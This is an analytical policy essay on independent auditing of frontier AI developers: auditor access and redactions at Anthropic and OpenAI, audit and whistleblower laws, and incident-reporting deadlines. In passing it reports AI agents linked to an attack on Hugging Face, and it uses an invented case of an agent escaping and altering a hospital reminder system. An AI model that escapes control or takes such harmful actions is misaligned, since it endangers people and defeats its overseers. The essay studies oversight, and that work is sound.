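According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk because of recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The company added that its own arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low". This case documents a link from disclosed incidents to a company's risk rating, and from there to an auditor's review. We can only infer that an undisclosed incident would leave the rating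 too low and give the auditor less reason to question it.

METR has also influenced what Anthropic publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

METR assessed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could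 help other developers move faster.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

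Anthropic redacted nothing from the review it could have vetoed, but it redacted most of the key evidence from the assessment based on deeper access. The number of redactions is a poor measure of an auditor's independence, because it depends on how many secrets the auditor saw and how useful they would be to competitors. Information about research speed is more useful to competitors than information about weaknesses in monitoring.

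### The terms of access

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR "employee-like access". It explained that some safety information was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so evaluators would examine it and publish their reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions, a point Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also emphasises.

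Other evaluators have weaker terms. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting, describes negotiations in which both companies sought control over what auditors would publish. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. After an incident, a delay could do more harm than a redaction, since other developers might keep running agents with the same flaw in the meantime.

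| Arrangement | What the auditor could examine | What the company could remove, block or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, July–August | Transcripts, messages and interviews over six days | Any non-public information, except the general scope and terms |
| Misalignment review at Anthropic, October | Internal risk report only | Any part, or the whole review |
| Research-speed assessment at Anthropic, August–October | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions existed |
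| METR's employee-like access at Anthropic, announced in October | Internal tools, using company equipment and workspace | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| Four embedded assessors at OpenAI, announced in November | Depends on each agreed scope | Confidential information; OpenAI may also request delays |

METR's staff have employee-like access at Anthropic, which lets them look for incidents but does not by itself give them a right to be told about them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes a September passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed reporting incidents among the tasks of embedded evaluators, without specifying a recipient or deadline. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

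The terms OpenAI announced on scope, redaction and delay do not require it to tell an assessor about a new incident, and they do not give the assessor a right to alert a regulator. A right to redact publications does not settle whether an assessor may privately warn a regulator, because such a warning is not a publication. That would depend on the confidentiality clauses in each contract.

A separate deadline for telling auditors could be useful, because an auditor who learns of an incident later than the regulator can still investigate it but cannot help contain it. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's team arrived nine days after OpenAI says it linked its agents to the attack. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, the first report to the AI Office was due after five days.

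SE Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Unlike financial auditors, it does not take payment from the companies for these assessments, and it has published conclusions that Anthropic would have preferred to avoid. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic granted METR access voluntarily and could withdraw it, perhaps just after an incident, when an auditor would need it most.

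### Laws on auditing AI developers

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Annual audits are too slow for emergencies, since auditors might not examine a February failure until the following winter. But they could deter companies from hiding incidents by making it more likely that someone later finds them.

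California's SB 53 does not require an independent audit, and Singer and colleagues describe it as relying on public bodies for verification. Two Californian bills from 2025, as introduced, proposed a larger role for private auditors. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. Registering auditors might improve their quality, but it would not give them information about incidents.

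California is not allowed to share with auditors the confidential incident reports it receives. This restriction applies to the state, so a developer could still give an auditor copies of its own reports. A contract or an audit law could require the developer to send the auditor every incident report and follow-up on the day it files them. This would take little effort, and the auditor could check each report against the logs while they still existed.

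Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. These experts would not depend on an invitation from the developer. They could presumably use incident reports that the AI Office already holds, although the article does not say so.

### When a financial auditor must go to the regulator

Financial auditors in the United States have had a duty to act on illegal conduct since 1995, when Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. An auditor who finds that a listed company may have broken the law must determine whether it probably did. If so, the auditor must tell management and make sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.

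The regulator becomes involved only if the company fails to respond. The auditor must report its conclusions to the full board if it finds that the illegal act has a material effect on the financial statements, that management and the board have not taken timely and appropriate action, and that this failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.

After the board receives that report, the company has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy in time, it must give the SEC its own report within one more business day, even if it also resigns.

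Such notices are rare, perhaps because companies correct problems to avoid them, or because auditors seldom find all the conditions met. The fixed deadlines also begin late in the process. Until the auditor reports to the board, it only has to act "as soon as practicable", so months could pass between the first suspicion and the one-day deadline.

An AI law could use the same sequence as Section 10A. An auditor who found an unreported incident would tell the developer's board, the developer would have one business day to notify the authority, and the auditor would notify the authority if the developer didn't. But the duty would need to cover dangerous events as well as the illegal acts that Section 10A focuses on, or it would leave a large gap. California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, so an auditor who had known of it in July could not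 have accused OpenAI of illegally failing to report it there.

Financial auditors also have leverage that AI auditors lack. A listed company needs an audit, and it must publicly disclose an auditor's resignation within four business days. An AI developer that loses a voluntary auditor can operate without one. Illinois's requirement may change this for large developers in 2028, if replacing an auditor after a disagreement becomes difficult or visible.

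### Employees who report their company

Employees can reveal facts that a company has kept outside an auditor's scope. In its investigation, METR did not check when OpenAI realised its role in the Hugging Face attack, but two people gave Reuters an earlier date than the company's.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or correct the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. A developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them.

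SB 53 does not protect employees' disclosures to journalists or independent auditors. If the two people who spoke to Reuters were OpenAI employees, the law would not have protected those conversations, nor would it protect an engineer who took the same information to METR. METR's own staff are not the developer's employees, so the text does not appear to cover them either.

Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it, and report such disclosures and the company's response to officers and directors at least quarterly. This could get a warning past a manager who wants to suppress it, although an employee on a small team may doubt that their report would stay anonymous.

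In the invented hospital case, SB 53 might not protect an engineer who told the attorney general on day 10 that an agent had escaped and changed the settings of a hospital's reminder system. Nobody had yet connected the escape with an injury, so the company had no incident to report, and the change was far from a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency, but the engineer would have to identify a law the company had broken.

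The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects contractors, their staff and former employees as well as current employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It might therefore cover an embedded evaluator, though no court has tested this. It also protects disclosures to the press in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. But a whistleblower still has to suspect a breach of the law, so uncertainty over which AI incidents are reportable also makes it unclear who is protected.

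### How deadlines, fear and lawyers affect an audit

Suppose an auditor visits the developer in the hospital case on day 30. If the law had required a report by day 3, the auditor would find a dated statement that only one test had gone wrong, but would find five escapes in the logs. The auditor could then ask when engineers discovered the other four and whether anyone corrected the report. Without the early report, the auditor might see only the final number. Investigators used this method with Cruise's crash reports, so the benefit is documented for vehicles but only inferred for AI audits.

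An early disclosure can also lead to an audit. OpenAI brought in METR after both it and Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the incident. The day before the first visit, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have invited anyone if Hugging Face had stayed silent.

Fear of punishment could leave auditors with less evidence. A manager who might go to prison for a late report could ask engineers to phone instead of writing, or decide not to search older tests. Workers in experiments by Sloof and colleagues often hid mistakes from their manager, but nobody has measured how personal liability affects what staff tell an AI auditor. Automatic logs reduce the problem because they don't depend on staff being candid. METR's most useful evidence at OpenAI was a record of what the agents did. OpenAI still chose which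 logs to hand over, and it provided a fuller set only because the investigators asked questions.

The effect of lawyers is better documented, though the evidence comes from cybersecurity. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers were more willing to refuse external auditors than to refuse regulators or insurers. If lawyers ran the hospital inquiry and received its findings orally, the auditor could get the logs but would have to work out the cause alone. METR's work at OpenAI suggests that this could be difficult. Its investigators had thousands of hours' worth of material to read, could not test the main model, and had agreed not to study its training.

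A developer might also fear that showing its lawyers' analysis to an auditor would make it available to plaintiffs. In 2010 a US appeals court ruled that Dow Chemical had kept legal protection for documents prepared for a lawsuit even though it showed them to its financial auditor, Deloitte, partly because it could expect Deloitte to keep them confidential. An AI auditor who can publish findings or warn a regulator offers less assurance of confidentiality. Those powers make the auditor more useful to the public, but they could also give a developer's lawyers a stronger reason to withhold the cause of a failure. No court appears to have considered this for an AI audit.
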